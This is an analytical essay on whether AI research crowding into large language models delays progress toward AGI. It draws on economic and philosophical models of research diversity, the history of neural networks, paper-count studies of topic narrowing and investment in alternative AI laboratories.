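Alexander addresses his essay to people who dismiss worries about AGI because they think it needs a "new paradigm", a fundamentally different approach. He asks how different it would have to be. He traces the field from the neural networks of the 1950s to modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. He treats these as branches of a family tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI separates from the one leading to today's LLMs.

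The later the path to AGI splits from language models, the more of today's work AGI research will build on. LeCun would go back to deep learning and leave out LLMs, while Marcus would combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, since it seems a reasonable way to imitate how the brain learns.

He estimated the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected the next advance of that size to take about nine more years, and one as large as deep learning to take about 16. He also gave a 25 per cent chance that the wait would be as short as three years for the smaller advance, or five for the larger.

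These figures follow from assuming that the present is a random moment between two breakthroughs. If the last one came *a* years ago, the chance that the next will come within *x* years is *x* / (*a* + *x*). The transformer came 9 years ago, so the chance of the next breakthrough within 3 years is 3/12, or 25 per cent, and within 9 years it is 50 per cent.

The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, or 48 years for an advance as large as deep learning. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't guarantee that AGI is far off, but his method doesn't make a short wait likely either. He thinks its estimates are too long because the field now has many more researchers. That correction assumes that the new researchers are looking for new paradigms.

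His last argument bears more directly on Chollet's complaint. Alexander thinks frontier laboratories will not risk pursuing new paradigms while larger LLMs keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have "lying around", before scaling resumes where it left off.

Chollet could accept the first half of that as a description of the problem. If a better approach was already within reach, the field lost every year in which laboratories had no reason to pursue it. A quick recovery also depends on how developed those proposals are. An idea that a small group has spent years testing might be ready for a large computer within months, but one that exists only in an old paper, because the people who might have developed it went to work on LLMs, could take much longer.

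## Whether crowding into one method slows discovery

Philosophers and economists have studied how much a field gains by keeping a few people on an unpopular idea. Chollet and his opponents rely on this kind of theory, though they rarely spell it out, and their assumptions can both be true. Chollet assumes that a field discovers more when its people try many ideas, while his opponents assume that a field that grows tenfold will discover more even if most newcomers do the same thing.

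### Dividing people between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, told a story about chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that photographs give an individual chemist the better chance, so everyone takes photographs. Each chemist has chosen sensibly, but as a group they "are still working on the problem", because only model-building could have worked.

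Kitcher, a philosopher of science, asked when a community should keep some people on a method that everyone considers inferior. In his model, each method's chance of success approaches a ceiling as more people work on it. In the simplest version, each additional person raises that chance by less than the one before.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a method with *n* researchers succeeds with probability *m*(1 − e^(−*n*/25)), where *m* is the ceiling and e is a constant, about 2.718. The first 25 researchers raise the probability to 63 per cent of its ceiling, and the next 25 raise it only to 86 per cent. Method A has a ceiling of 0.6 and method B a ceiling of 0.3, and each succeeds or fails independently of the other.

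If 95 of 100 researchers work on method A and five on method B, A has a 58.7 per cent chance of success and B has a 5.4 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 60.9 per cent. If 25 researchers move from A to B, A's chance falls only to 56.4 per cent, while B's rises to 21 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 65.5 per cent, which is close to the highest that 100 researchers can achieve.

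With 1,000 researchers, a 95/5 split gives 70.4 per cent and a 70/30 split gives 72 per cent. So crowding still lowers the result, but the large crowded field does better than the small balanced one.

That result depends on B gaining people as the field grows. Five per cent of 1,000 is 50 people, more than the 30 who worked on B in the small balanced field. If all 900 newcomers instead join A and 25 of B's 30 researchers follow them, the chance of success is 62.2 per cent, lower than before the boom. B has to keep at least 16 of its 30 people for the larger field to have the better chance, so a fall in B's share of the field matters much less than a fall in the number of people working on it.

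The example also assumes that the two methods are independent. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that they could never both succeed, which makes variety more valuable. If B can work only where A also works, variety has no value. Chollet's hybrid of a neural network and program search differs from these cases because it would fail if either part failed. The table gives the percentage chance of reaching the goal in each case.

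| How the methods are related | 100 people, 95/5 | 100 people, 70/30 | 1,000 people, 95/5 | 1,000 people, 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never both succeed | 64.1 | 77.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| Independent | 60.9 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| B works only where A does | 58.7 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| The goal requires both | 3.2 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 18.0 |

Crowding does by far the most damage when the goal requires both methods, because everyone else has to wait for the five people working on B. Chollet's complaint is therefore stronger if LLMs are a component of AGI than if they are a rival route to it. But the larger field still does better in that row, as long as 5 per cent of the newcomers work on B.

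The remaining assumption is that returns diminish from the start. Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of people. If B needs 50 people to reach its ceiling, his formula implies that five people would achieve less than 3 per cent of B's potential, compared with 18 per cent in the example above, while thirty would achieve about 65 per cent. In such cases, keeping only a few people on an alternative is nearly useless. If the whole field is too small to bring even one method to its ceiling, Kitcher advises putting everyone on the better one.

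### Ambition and critical mass

Nobody directs scientists to the best split, but Kitcher thought ambition might move them towards it. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A researcher may prefer the inferior method because she has fewer competitors. In the invented example with 100 people, nobody gains by switching once 75 are on A and 25 on B. That split gives the field a 65.2 per cent chance of success, slightly below the maximum of 65.6. So the desire for credit would not by itself produce a 95/5 split.

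In a large research community, everyone may stay with the popular method when methods need a critical mass of researchers, because one person who leaves achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who moves a whole research group to the other method. A well-funded start-up, such as LeCun's AMI, can do something similar by hiring a group at once.

Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, warned that models of cognitive labor must not simplify so much that they stop explaining real scientific communities. In Kitcher's model, scientists competing for a prize know how many people use each method and how likely each method is to succeed. In AI, people can roughly count the researchers, but Sutton and Hassabis would give very different odds for LLMs. Kitcher also held the size of the workforce fixed, which he called "surely unreasonable",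 and the growth reply starts from that point.

### What money adds

Economists have found several reasons why researchers motivated by money crowd together more than they should. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) modelled a fixed number of researchers choosing among problems of different value. Someone who joins a popular problem gets the same chance of the reward as the people already working on it, but part of that chance is taken from them. The newcomer therefore gains more from joining than everyone else does.

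In the paper's smallest example, two researchers have two periods to work on a problem worth 3 and another worth 1. In each period, one person working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two people working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If both start on the valuable problem, their expected total is 2.5. If they start on one each, it is about 2.55. But once one researcher has chosen the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only about 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so both choose the valuable problem.

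The loss in that example is small. Hopenhayn and Squintani put the largest loss at about 20 per cent, in a rough calculation for their basic model, where researchers stay on one problem. In that model, popular problems attract too many people only if each doubling of the number of researchers raises the chance of discovery by a smaller percentage than the last. They think the loss could be far larger when researchers move on to new problems, because that adds two causes of crowding. Whoever solves a problem forces everyone else working on it to bear the cost of moving, and individual researchers have too little reason to leave a valuable problem for later.

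Their model covers the choice between different problems, which they distinguish from the choice between different approaches to one problem. So it applies more to the choice between building a better chatbot and working on AGI than to the choice between LLMs and program synthesis. It also leaves out people who enter research because it has become more lucrative.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) does allow the number of competing companies to grow. It finds that higher rewards can speed up invention but send it in a worse direction. Suppose a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, and that whichever comes second loses half its value. Society gets 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. But the drug is quicker to invent, and companies become more tempted to start with it as more rivals join, because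 each worries that another will get there first.

They then estimated how much this happened with Covid-19. In the best allocation, 74 per cent more firms would have worked on vaccines during the first half of 2020. Most of that gap disappeared when they assumed that firms would earn the full social value of their inventions. The gap therefore came mainly from vaccines paying their makers too little, with racing playing a minor part.

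The comparison with AI works if chatbots reduce what a later, more general system could earn, because they already do much of its work. If LLMs make that system easier to build or more valuable, the incentive to rush LLMs out may do less harm or even help. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, also found that firms sometimes choose projects that are too difficult, because they can keep more of the value. They argued that prizes may fail to correct the direction of research even when they produce the right amount of it, because prizes don't account for what people could have discovered instead. The ARC Prize has the same problem, since it encourages any approach that solves its grid puzzles, including an LLM with enough extra training.

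### Work that pays off too late

A company can have a good reason to neglect a technology even when everyone expects it to matter. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gave the example of alternatives to petrol. Kortum (2012), in his *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, asked, "Why don't we have better electric cars by now?" In Acemoglu's example, an engineer who improves a petrol car can sell the improvement now. If she improves an electric car before people want one, somebody else will probably have improved it further by the time they do, and she will earn nothing.

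Acemoglu's simplest model has two periods. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that buyers switch to electric cars in the second period, and an 80 per cent chance that somebody else improves on the engineer's work before then. By his formula, a successful improvement to the petrol car is worth 11 times as much to her as one to the electric car. If each improvement raises a car's quality by 20 per cent, the petrol improvement is worth only about 2.7 times as much to society. The ratio is smaller for society because it also benefits from later improvements that build on hers, which earn her nothing.

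A company that improves an LLM can likewise start charging for it at once. One that improves program search may have nothing to sell for years, and by then its rivals may have built on its published work. Chollet therefore has reason to expect companies to neglect such work even if investors share his view of what AGI needs. But Acemoglu's result requires a good chance that the alternative will eventually take over, and if program synthesis never does, the companies that ignored it made the right choice.

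Acemoglu also thought that variety among researchers could partly correct the problem. Some will work on an unfashionable technology because they have the right skills, expect the switch to it sooner than others do, or enjoy the work. Chollet seems a good example, since he worked on his puzzles for years before they had any commercial value.

Competition may also lower the quality of research. *Competition and Quality in Science*, a study of structural biology in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found that researchers did poorer work on more competitive projects. That supports Jones's complaint about rushed papers, although biologists racing to describe the same molecule compete more directly than most people working on LLMs.

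### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

In Kitcher's model, additional people become less useful as a method gets crowded. But a technology can also improve as more people use it, which attracts still more users. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how small early accidents can then determine which technology dominates, even if it is the worse one.

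Suppose method A is worth 10 to the first team that adopts it and gains 1 with each team that does. Method B starts at 7 but gains 2 with each team. The first team chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second. After ten teams A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 27 if all ten had chosen it, even though each team chose the method that was worth more to it at the time. A subsidy of a little over 3 would have been enough for the first team to choose B, but the eleventh would need more than 13. In an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur drew the same lesson for policy, that modest incentives cannot always displace an established technology. A million-dollar prize is a modest incentive compared with what companies spend on LLMs.

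Nuclear power is a common example. The United States chose light-water reactors for its submarines, companies then used the same design for power stations, and other designs fell behind.

Economists disagree about what counts as lock-in. An article on FindLaw, a legal reference site, reserves the word for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. By that standard, LLMs are not a case of lock-in, since nobody yet knows of a better route to AGI. Chollet's argument depends only on the weaker claim that if researchers never develop the alternatives, they will not find out whether one of them is better.

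In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software people already have, even if other ideas are better. Graphics chips, first built for video games, do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and neural networks consist largely of such arithmetic. A search through possible programs keeps branching in different directions, which graphics chips handle much less well. When researchers compare the two on the available machines, program search therefore starts with a disadvantage that has nothing to do with whether it could lead to AGI.

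This weakens Alexander's argument that the computing power companies bought for LLMs will be ready for whatever comes next. It will be ready for a new kind of neural network, and probably for the network in Chollet's hybrid, but it may be of little use for the hybrid's search. Hooker's argument has limits too, because an idea may be testable only on hardware that suits it. If developers had spread their money over many kinds of chip, each might have been too slow to properly test the method it suited.

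### When secrecy keeps ideas alive

Chollet wants more variety and more sharing, but sharing can reduce variety. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated researchers choose between a familiar method and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They test the method they are using, see results from the colleagues they are in contact with, and then use whichever method looks better.

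If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the new method, and then nobody tests it again and discovers the mistake. If people see only a few colleagues' results, somebody is more likely to keep testing it. Zollman found that less connected groups settled on the better method more often, though they took longer.

Suppose three laboratories each run a small trial of a good new idea, and each trial has a 40 per cent chance of making the idea look bad. All three abandon the idea 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) if each keeps its result private and acts on it, but 35.2 per cent of the time if they share their results and follow the majority.

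Secrecy keeps laboratories working on bad ideas in the same way. If an idea is worthless and each trial has a 40 per cent chance of making it look good, at least one secretive laboratory carries on 78.4 per cent of the time. Laboratories that share results and follow the majority would carry on 35.2 per cent of the time. Zollman's result is also less general than it first appeared. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reported in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that it holds mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the methods are nearly equal and researchers have little data.

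AGI research is probably hard in that sense, so secrecy could in principle have protected some alternatives. Secrecy could also help with Acemoglu's problem, since a laboratory that hides a long-term idea stops its rivals from building on it before it becomes profitable. Sutskever may be protecting an unusual approach by not discussing it.

But secrecy preserves variety only if it hides which method looks promising. Although OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, anyone could see that ChatGPT had succeeded. Its rivals therefore knew which direction to follow, though they had to work out the details themselves. OpenAI had also published its scaling laws and described GPT-3 in 2020, before it became so secretive, and those papers had already given other laboratories a reason to copy it.

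The secrecy Chollet complained about may even have reduced variety. He said big laboratories had kept bad results to themselves. Those results would have been evidence against relying on LLMs alone, and might have encouraged some people to try something else. In Zollman's model, hiding discouraging results helps keep people using the method that produced them, which here was already the popular one. The model therefore gives little reason to think that this secrecy made up for the crowding, even setting aside any work laboratories repeated because of it.

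### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks, the technology that now dominates AI, were once a neglected method. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what such networks could learn. For example, a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding more layers would not produce interesting results.

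In the usual account, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* halted research on neural networks. Money and people moved to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Neural networks recovered only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. On this account, two influential critics and the many researchers who followed them delayed the field by 17 years.

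The sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned this story in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). By his account, neural networks were already losing support to symbolic AI before the book appeared. Researchers knew that a single layer was too limited, but had no good way to train several. The book gave a reason for a choice that much of the field was already making. Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Kunihiko Fukushima and others continued to work on neural networks throughout the 1970s.

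The field was therefore closer to 95/5 than to 100/0, and the critics probably caused only part of the neglect. Crowding may still have caused some of the delay. Paul Werbos described a form of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone followed it up. If more people had been working on neural networks, someone might have seen its importance years before 1986.

An earlier start might have made less difference than those years suggest, because the computers were too slow. Neural networks did not take over image recognition until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained one on graphics chips with more than a million labelled images. Hooker uses this delay as an example of her hardware lottery. More researchers in the 1970s could have produced better algorithms, but not the chips or the internet's supply of pictures. A neglected approach to AGI today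 might also need hardware or data that doesn't exist yet, or it might need only a few researchers with a new idea.

Neural networks are also an unusually favourable example, since people remember the neglected ideas that succeeded. Acemoglu cautioned that even several cases in which variety would have helped don't show that it was the better choice beforehand. Kitcher's examples include both a success and a failure. Alexander du Toit kept arguing for continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out, and he was right. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning materials released, long after most other chemists had given up the theory. He was wrong, but Kitcher thought it "no bad thing" for the community of chemists that Priestley and a few others had given the theory every last chance.

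## Whether published research narrowed

Kitcher's model suggests that losing people harms a neglected method much more than becoming a smaller part of a growing field does. Nobody has a full list of who works on what in AI, so several research teams have counted papers by topic instead. They agree that a large share of AI papers are now about LLMs. It is harder to tell whether this reduced the amount of other research, because many of the figures are shares rather than counts.

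### Variety before ChatGPT

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) studied the AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website for sharing work before peer review. It used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers. The model produced 750 topics, such as privacy and recommendation systems, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

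They measured variety in three ways. The first measure, balance, is high when papers are spread evenly over the topics. The second, which the economist Martin Weitzman devised to measure biodiversity, depends on the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. The third, Rao-Stirling diversity, accounts for both by multiplying each pair of topics' shares of papers by the distance between them and adding up the results.

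Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, but stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different selection of papers, a different topic model and an equal number of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, and variety fell in some versions. This is good evidence that AI research stopped becoming more varied, and weaker evidence that its variety fell.

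LLMs can hardly have caused this. Variety stopped rising in the year Google published the transformer, and the data end three months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Klinger and colleagues were concerned about deep learning as a whole. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which sorted AI papers into 150 topics, also found a group of topics in decline and tentatively suggested that deep learning had overshadowed them. Program search is mostly outside deep learning, so it may have been short of researchers before the excitement about LLMs began, and OpenAI bears little of the blame for any shortage that early.

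Klinger and colleagues also warned that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. Suppose ten topics have 100 papers each, and some years later one has 5,500 and the others have 500 each. The usual index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, rises from 0.10 to about 0.33, which is roughly its value for a field divided equally among three topics. Yet every topic has at least five times as many papers as before.

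They found that companies' research was less varied than other research. They repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company papers scored lower on every measure of variety. Companies published relatively more on language, vision and computing hardware, and relatively less on symbolic methods. The results were much less clear when they compared individual organisations. Only five of the 18 estimated differences between companies and other organisations were statistically significant, though all five indicated that companies' research was narrower.

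Companies took part in only a minority of the papers, though the 15 most active contributed to about a quarter of those from 2015 to 2019. Their own choices could therefore explain part of the stagnation, but probably not all. Companies may also have influenced other researchers, since papers with a company author received about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest. But Stanford, MIT and some other leading American universities were also among the institutions with the narrowest research. Klinger and colleagues could not tell whether these universities had followed the companies or had reached the same view of what was worth studying.

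### The decline across computer science

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025 in five disciplines, including about 440,000 in computer science. For each year, it measured how much vocabulary differed between randomly chosen pairs of papers. The main version of this measure used technical terms taken from the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections, with 100,000 pairs for each discipline and year.

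The measure is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let *P* and *Q* be the proportions in which two papers use each term, and let *M* be the average of the two. The distance is

√[½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)],

where each sum runs over all the terms. It is 0 if the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. Suppose one paper consists half of the term "search" and half of "logic", and the other consists half of "search" and half of "neural network". They overlap by half, and the distance between them is about 0.71.

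Two random papers have very little in common, so the average distance is close to 1. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, almost in a straight line. That is a larger change than it sounds. If the overlapping terms were equally common in both papers, as in the example, a fall from 0.98 to 0.964 would mean the overlap had grown from about 4 to 7 per cent. In mathematics and physics the average distance hardly changed.

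The fall began long before ChatGPT and appears to have slowed slightly since 2021. The average distance fell by about 0.0019 a year until 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterwards. The data cover only three years after 2022, and the slowdown was not statistically significant when Bekkerman and colleagues gave more weight to the years they had measured more precisely. They attribute the long decline to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and later generative AI. Even if the decline did not speed up, LLMs may have prolonged it, since nobody knows whether variety would have recovered without them.

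The decline is also across computer science as a whole, so it can happen without any narrowing inside AI. If AI grows from 20 per cent of computer science papers to 50 per cent, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4 per cent to 25 per cent. The average distance between papers would then fall even if AI researchers' ideas were as varied as before.

Reference lists nearly doubled in length between 2015 and 2025, which may also explain some of the fall. "Neural information processing systems", the full name of the leading AI conference NeurIPS, rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms. That name appears mostly in citations, so two papers can look more alike because both cite work from the conference.

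In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that AI research is broadening. They used an LLM to label the topics of 13,388 papers that attracted attention on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between May 2023 and April 2026. They then measured entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over more topics. It stayed at around 7.9 bits, the value for about 240 equally common topics.

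That result can't show what changed when ChatGPT came out, because the data begin half a year later. The papers are also only 2 to 3 per cent of everything on arXiv, and the count treats different names for the same topic as separate topics. After Du and colleagues merged such names, five topics covered 56 per cent of the papers. One was LLMs, and two others were models that combine language with images. A field can keep producing new topics even if most of them are about LLMs.

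### How many papers were about something else

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted key phrases from 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The conferences were ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. In each year through 2022, fewer than 340 papers had a key phrase containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and to 3,720 of the 19,800 papers accepted in 2025.

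By this count, papers without such a phrase nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,080 in 2025. LLM papers rose from about 4 per cent of the total to 19 per cent, but they account for less than a third of the growth.

The count misses many LLM papers because they may be described as work on topics such as reasoning or preference alignment. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 20 conferences, shows that each of those two topics had passed 200 papers a year by 2025. However many LLM papers the count misses, other work shrank only if they made up more than about 58 per cent of the 2025 total.

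| LLM papers as a share of the 2025 total | Other papers in 2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (keyword count) | 16,080 | +92% |
| 26% | 14,650 | +75% |
| 40% | 11,880 | +42% |
| 50% | 9,900 | +18% |
| 58% | 8,320 | −1% |
| 65% | 6,930 | −17% |

The real threshold is probably higher, because the keyword also missed LLM papers in 2022. If there were really 1,000 of them that year, there were fewer other papers than the keyword count implies, and LLM papers would have to make up 61 per cent of the 2025 total for the number of other papers to have fallen below its 2022 level.

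A broader count suggests that the share was well below this. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a small LLM to identify LLM papers from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers at 77 computer science conferences, under a wide definition that included BERT. In 2024, LLM papers made up more than 60 per cent of papers at language conferences, around 20 per cent at machine learning conferences and about 10 per cent in computer vision. Applying those rates to the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied gives about 3,700 LLM papers out of 14,399, or 26 per cent.

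The five conferences accepted about 5,400 more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Even if every additional paper had been about LLMs, LLM papers would have made up only 46 per cent of the total. Other work would have had to shrink by more than a fifth in one year to fall below its 2022 level.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which also used an LLM to read the papers, estimates that about 40 per cent of the 5,285 papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025 used LLMs in their methods. The roughly 3,170 that did not outnumber all 2,687 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2022. The 40 per cent includes papers that used an LLM only as a tool, for instance to label data.

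Suppose the same 40 per cent applied at ICLR and ICML, and every ACL paper was about LLMs. Two thirds of the computer vision papers at CVPR would still have to be about LLMs to reach the 58 per cent threshold. So it is very unlikely that other work shrank across the five conferences combined.

But much of this other work was not an alternative route to AGI. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. That increase could account for about a quarter of the growth in papers without the language-model keyword. Diffusion models are part of the same deep-learning boom as language models, and are unlikely to be the variety Chollet wanted.

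Sutton thinks reinforcement learning is the right approach, and Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on it grew from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, which kept its share of the total at about 6 per cent. But their count does not separate the kind of work Sutton favours from the use of reinforcement learning to train LLMs. They suspect that this use explains some of the recent growth, and Du and colleagues saw a surge in it in mid-2025.

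### Topics that lost papers

Some areas did shrink or stop growing. At ACL, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Papers on several other traditional tasks, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to, levelled off or declined while the conference nearly tripled in size. Khanbayov and Kurban interpret this as LLMs displacing the older topics.

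LLM papers may have crowded out other work at ACL as a whole. If 60 per cent of its 2,755 papers in 2024 were about LLMs, about 1,100 were on other topics. ACL accepted 1,651 papers in 2022, so the number on other topics fell unless more than a third of the 2022 papers were already about LLMs, in the broad sense that includes BERT. That share is quite possible, given how much attention Bender and colleagues found BERT was getting.

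A topic can also lose papers because researchers have solved the problem or found a better tool. When one LLM can translate, summarise and answer questions, researchers have less reason to build a separate system for each task. Losing that work would delay AGI only if it would have led to ideas that LLM researchers missed. Bender and colleagues might well say it would have, since they wanted methods that capture meaning.

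Researchers have also moved between conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed active researchers in natural language processing. ACL and its sister conferences received about 80 per cent of these researchers' papers from 2015 to 2020, but only 63 per cent by 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 per cent to 31 per cent. Some of the apparent growth in machine learning and loss at ACL therefore comes from the same people publishing at different conferences.

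*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found declines in machine learning too, by comparing the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. The number of LLM papers rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and several topics in computer vision grew even faster. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, including classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience without acting.

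The measured trend in offline reinforcement learning depends heavily on how papers are counted. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers peaked at 1.6 times its 2022 level within the following three years. The two studies cover different periods and define topics differently, so both may be right. Neither result shows that the field abandoned a route to AGI, but together they mean we can't safely assume that all research outside LLMs grew.

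### Program synthesis and other alternatives

These totals give little information about the approaches Chollet and his allies had in mind. Three of the most relevant are program synthesis, neurosymbolic AI (which combines neural networks with explicit rules) and cognitive architectures (which are designed to reproduce how memory, attention and planning work together in a mind). None of the three is among the 20 topics that Khanbayov and Kurban rank highest for volume and growth. The ranking includes topics with fewer than 200 papers at their main conference in nine years, so these three approaches probably had few papers at the five conferences, at least under those names.

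We can't tell from that whether they shrank. Klinger and colleagues come closest to answering this. They found that topics typical of arXiv's "Artificial Intelligence" category, which tend to concern symbolic methods, had lost share by 2020. But 60 per cent of the AI papers in their data dated from after 2018, and in a field growing that fast, a topic can lose share and still gain papers.

Program synthesis is especially hard to track, because one of their topics probably mixed research on it with research on teaching people to program. The topic's main words included "program", "induction" and "syntax", but it was most typical of papers on computers and society.

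The five conferences may also be the wrong place to look. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* reports that journal articles give more space to older subjects such as expert systems, while conference papers lean towards deep learning and robotics. Many program synthesis researchers publish at programming-language conferences, which are not among the five. A count that followed named researchers across all these venues would be better evidence about Chollet's complaint.

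Khanbayov and Kurban counted 4 papers on world models, LeCun's preferred approach, in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The number grew rapidly during the LLM boom but was still only 0.2 per cent of the total. Their keyword first appears in 2023, but David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber presented a well-known paper on world models at NeurIPS in 2018. The count therefore misses some earlier work and probably exaggerates the growth.

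### What paper counts miss

Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of computer science papers grew faster after 2022, and they associate this with researchers' use of LLMs. If researchers now write papers more quickly, the near doubling of other work at the five conferences overstates the increase in research effort. But the effort per paper would have to fall by almost half before the total effort on this work dropped below its 2022 level.

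Companies also do much work that they never publish. Xia and colleagues found that technology companies led the publication of LLM research in its early years and that universities had largely caught up by 2024, but company authorship can also fall because companies have become more secretive. If most of the unpublished work is about LLMs, papers understate how much of the field's effort goes to them. Papers would also leave out any unpublished company work on alternatives.

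A count of papers also gives the transformer paper the same weight as any small improvement to it. If the best researchers in a neglected area left and newcomers wrote the same number of weaker papers, the totals would not change. For example, if 60 of 100 experienced people in program synthesis moved to LLMs and 60 new doctoral students replaced them, the area might publish as much as before, but it would have lost most of the people who knew which ideas had already failed.

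## Whether money, researchers and computing power left the alternatives

Figures on money, jobs and computers can show losses that counts of papers miss. It also matters whether an approach lost resources, gained some but far less than LLMs did, or received money that nobody would have put into AI without ChatGPT. Investors have recently given a few well-known alternatives very large sums, while some research inside the big laboratories seems to have lost out.

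### Money for other approaches

In May 2026 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in GeekWire about twelve AI laboratories. Investors valued each at more than $1 billion, although none had a product on general sale, and together they had raised more than $29 billion. Etzioni thinks each of them argues, in some form, that larger LLMs will not reach AGI.

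Several of them nevertheless work on LLMs. Thinking Machines Lab had released only a tool for adapting existing models, and Reflection AI is building LLMs with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The table roughly sorts the twelve by what is publicly known about their work.

| Relation to LLMs | Laboratories | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly a different approach | World Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs | $3.3 billion |
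| Robots, partly using models trained on language and images | Physical Intelligence | $1 billion |
| New chips, or AI for designing chips | Unconventional AI, Ricursive Intelligence | $0.8 billion |
| Builds on LLMs | Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Humans& | $4.6 billion |
| Too little is public to say | Project Prometheus, Safe Superintelligence, Recursive Superintelligence | $19.9 billion |

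Only about 11 per cent of the money clearly went to approaches other than LLMs. More than half went to a single company, Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus.

LeCun's AMI Labs departs most clearly from large language models, saying that "real intelligence does not start in language". Fortune (2025) reported in December that LeCun hoped to raise €500 million for the company. According to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), it had raised about €890 million ($1.03 billion) by March for systems "centered on world models".

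David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Silver and Sutton had argued in a 2025 essay that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, so the company's approach is close to what Sutton thinks the field neglected.

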